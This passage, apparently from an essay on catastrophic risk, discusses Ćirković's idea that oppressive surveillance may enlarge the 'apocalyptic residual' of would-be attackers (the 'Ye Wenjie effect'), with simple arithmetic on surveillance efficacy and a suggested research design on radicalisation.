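Ćirković's second proposal concerns the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would want such a catastrophe. He argues that this group is not fixed and that totalitarian rule may drive more people into it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after suffering in China's Cultural Revolution. He recommends research on what causes radicalisation and how to reverse it.

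He also fears a vicious circle in which surveillance makes a society more oppressive, which creates more would-be attackers and so seems to justify more surveillance. How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stopped 90 per cent of attackers, their number would have to grow tenfold to cancel the benefit, but if it stopped only 30 per cent, a 43 per cent increase would be enough.

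Ćirković's main illustration of the effect is fictional, so nobody knows whether increases of that size are realistic. Researchers could compare the experiences of people who have attempted mass killings with those of similar people who turned away from violence. They would have few cases, but they would not have to monitor the whole population or describe a new weapon.
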